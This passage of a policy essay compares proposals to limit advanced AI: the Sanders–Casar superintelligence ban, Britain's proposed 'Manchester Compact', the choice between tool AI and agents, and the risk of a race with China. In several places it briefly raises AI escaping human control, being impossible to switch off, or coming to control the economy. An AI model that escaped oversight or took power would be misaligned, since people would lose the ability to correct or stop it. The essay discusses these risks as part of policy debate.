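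*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, proposed banning AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. The bill they introduced would ban only AI that exceeds people across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The change matters because many existing models already match people at a broad range of tasks. The threshold for the pause is still low. Aguirre cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the pause would apply to new models trained with half that many.

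The bill sorts systems mainly by ability rather than by autonomy. It would ban a Scientist AI that surpassed people in most fields, even if it only answered questions, but would not ban a less capable agent that made a company's payments unsupervised. A milder proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, targets agents, but Common Dreams reports that it would produce only voluntary guidelines.

Sanders and Casar's bill has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), though several employees of leading AI companies support it. Casar has since suggested a narrower law against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI.

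### The British proposal

In Britain, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argued that the country needs AI as a tool for its citizens, but that the leading companies are trying to build systems that outcompete people. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham hopes its members will sign a "Manchester Compact" that November.

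10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good. These aims do not rule out agents, provided people can direct and stop them.

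The first aim is the hardest to meet. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the UK AI Security Institute told Burnham there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. If governments took this aim literally, they would have to stop companies from building such systems until the evidence improved. Burnham has not proposed that, and his government has not yet published the standards that would show how strict the compact might be.

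### Where the law could draw a line

The same language model can serve as a tool or an agent, so a law has to regulate how people use it. Regulating use is manageable when a company runs the model on its own computers, but much harder once anyone can download a copy and connect it to other software.

Rules about dangerous abilities have a different problem, which is that they can cover AI that already exists. The American bill forbids anyone to develop or possess a system with a "precursor" trait, defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. One such trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that Sanders and Casar say today's models can automate such research, so by their account the bill would outlaw AI that companies already have. Supporters who want to stop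 the most advanced work may not mind. But Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and companies would need to know which systems they could keep.

Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, objects that superintelligence has no agreed definition. He would apply existing laws, such as those against fraud and hacking, to what AI does, and fill any gaps with narrow rules. Courts would then have a specific act to judge, but usually only after the damage is done, which is too late if people can no longer switch the system off.

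Aviation suggests a more workable kind of rule. European regulators required two pilots on commercial jets without having to define autonomy. Lawmakers could likewise require a person to approve every drug trial, large bank transfer or missile launch, whatever software proposed it. Inspectors could check whether someone had signed, but not whether that person had thought about the decision. Such rules would keep people involved in the listed decisions but would do little about an AI that found a harmful course of action not on the list.

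### Whether rivals would keep to the rules

Raus expects China to ignore any ban, leaving American companies behind Chinese ones such as DeepSeek. President Trump also treats AI as a race, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The bill would require the new department to seek international agreements, but its pause would start immediately, whether or not other countries joined. Casar replies that no other industry relies on voluntary promises based on companies' own tolerance for risk. His reply supports making the rules compulsory but doesn't address the worry about China.

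Whether competition makes a ban impossible depends partly on what each government expects to gain. Suppose a government values a superintelligence it controls at 10 and losing control of one at −40. If it thinks it has a 60% chance of keeping control, building one is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 40 = −10, so it would rather hold back if its rival does too. If it believes the rival will build one anyway, holding back won't prevent the disaster and will give up the chance of winning. If it puts the chance of control at 90%, building one is worth 5, so it has a reason to build even if its rival holds back.

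An agreement is therefore possible only if governments doubt they could control superintelligence and can check that others are not building it. Aguirre thinks the United States and China must each decide against building it for their own reasons before they sign anything. Inspectors could then use the chip supply chain to catch cheating. He concedes that the world has a poor record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want. He cites armies' choice not to make cloned soldiers as an example of voluntary restraint. But a cloned soldier would take about 18 years to grow up, so armies gave up very little.

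Trump, at least, does not seem to have such doubts. He told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he has also written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A serious accident might change a government's estimate of its chances faster than any treaty negotiation, though Aguirre hopes people can be persuaded without an accident.

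### Power for whoever owns the tools

Even if every country kept to the rules, AI that always obeyed could make its owners dangerously powerful. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out their orders, and some refuse. A government with obedient machines could read everyone's messages and arrest its critics without persuading thousands of officials to take part. Requiring human approval would not help if the person giving it was abusing the system.

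A strict limit to tool AI would preserve some of this protection. If software could draw up a list of people to arrest but not act on it, officers would still have to make the arrests. Obedient agents would remove the need for those officers. The danger of concentrated power is therefore a better argument against directed agents than against tool AI, although even tool AI can help a small group do what used to take a large one.

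Enforcing the rules could also concentrate power. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, but objects that the American bill would let a cabinet department decide which systems may go ahead, and warns that politicians could abuse that power. A pause might make the industry less concentrated if it stopped all the leading companies and let smaller ones catch up. If it stopped only some of the leading companies, or if only the largest could afford to qualify for a charter, it would protect the companies already in front.

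Supporters of limits can answer that autonomous AI would do little to spread power more widely. Aguirre expects the race to build it to leave a few giant companies, and eventually the AI itself, in control of much of the economy. He wants public and non-profit organisations to build AI too, and governments to share out its benefits.

He also describes AI that mostly obeys its user but refuses to break the law or harm other people. Such an AI could do some of what a conscientious officer does, but somebody would have to decide what it should refuse, and if the government decided, it might never include its own orders.
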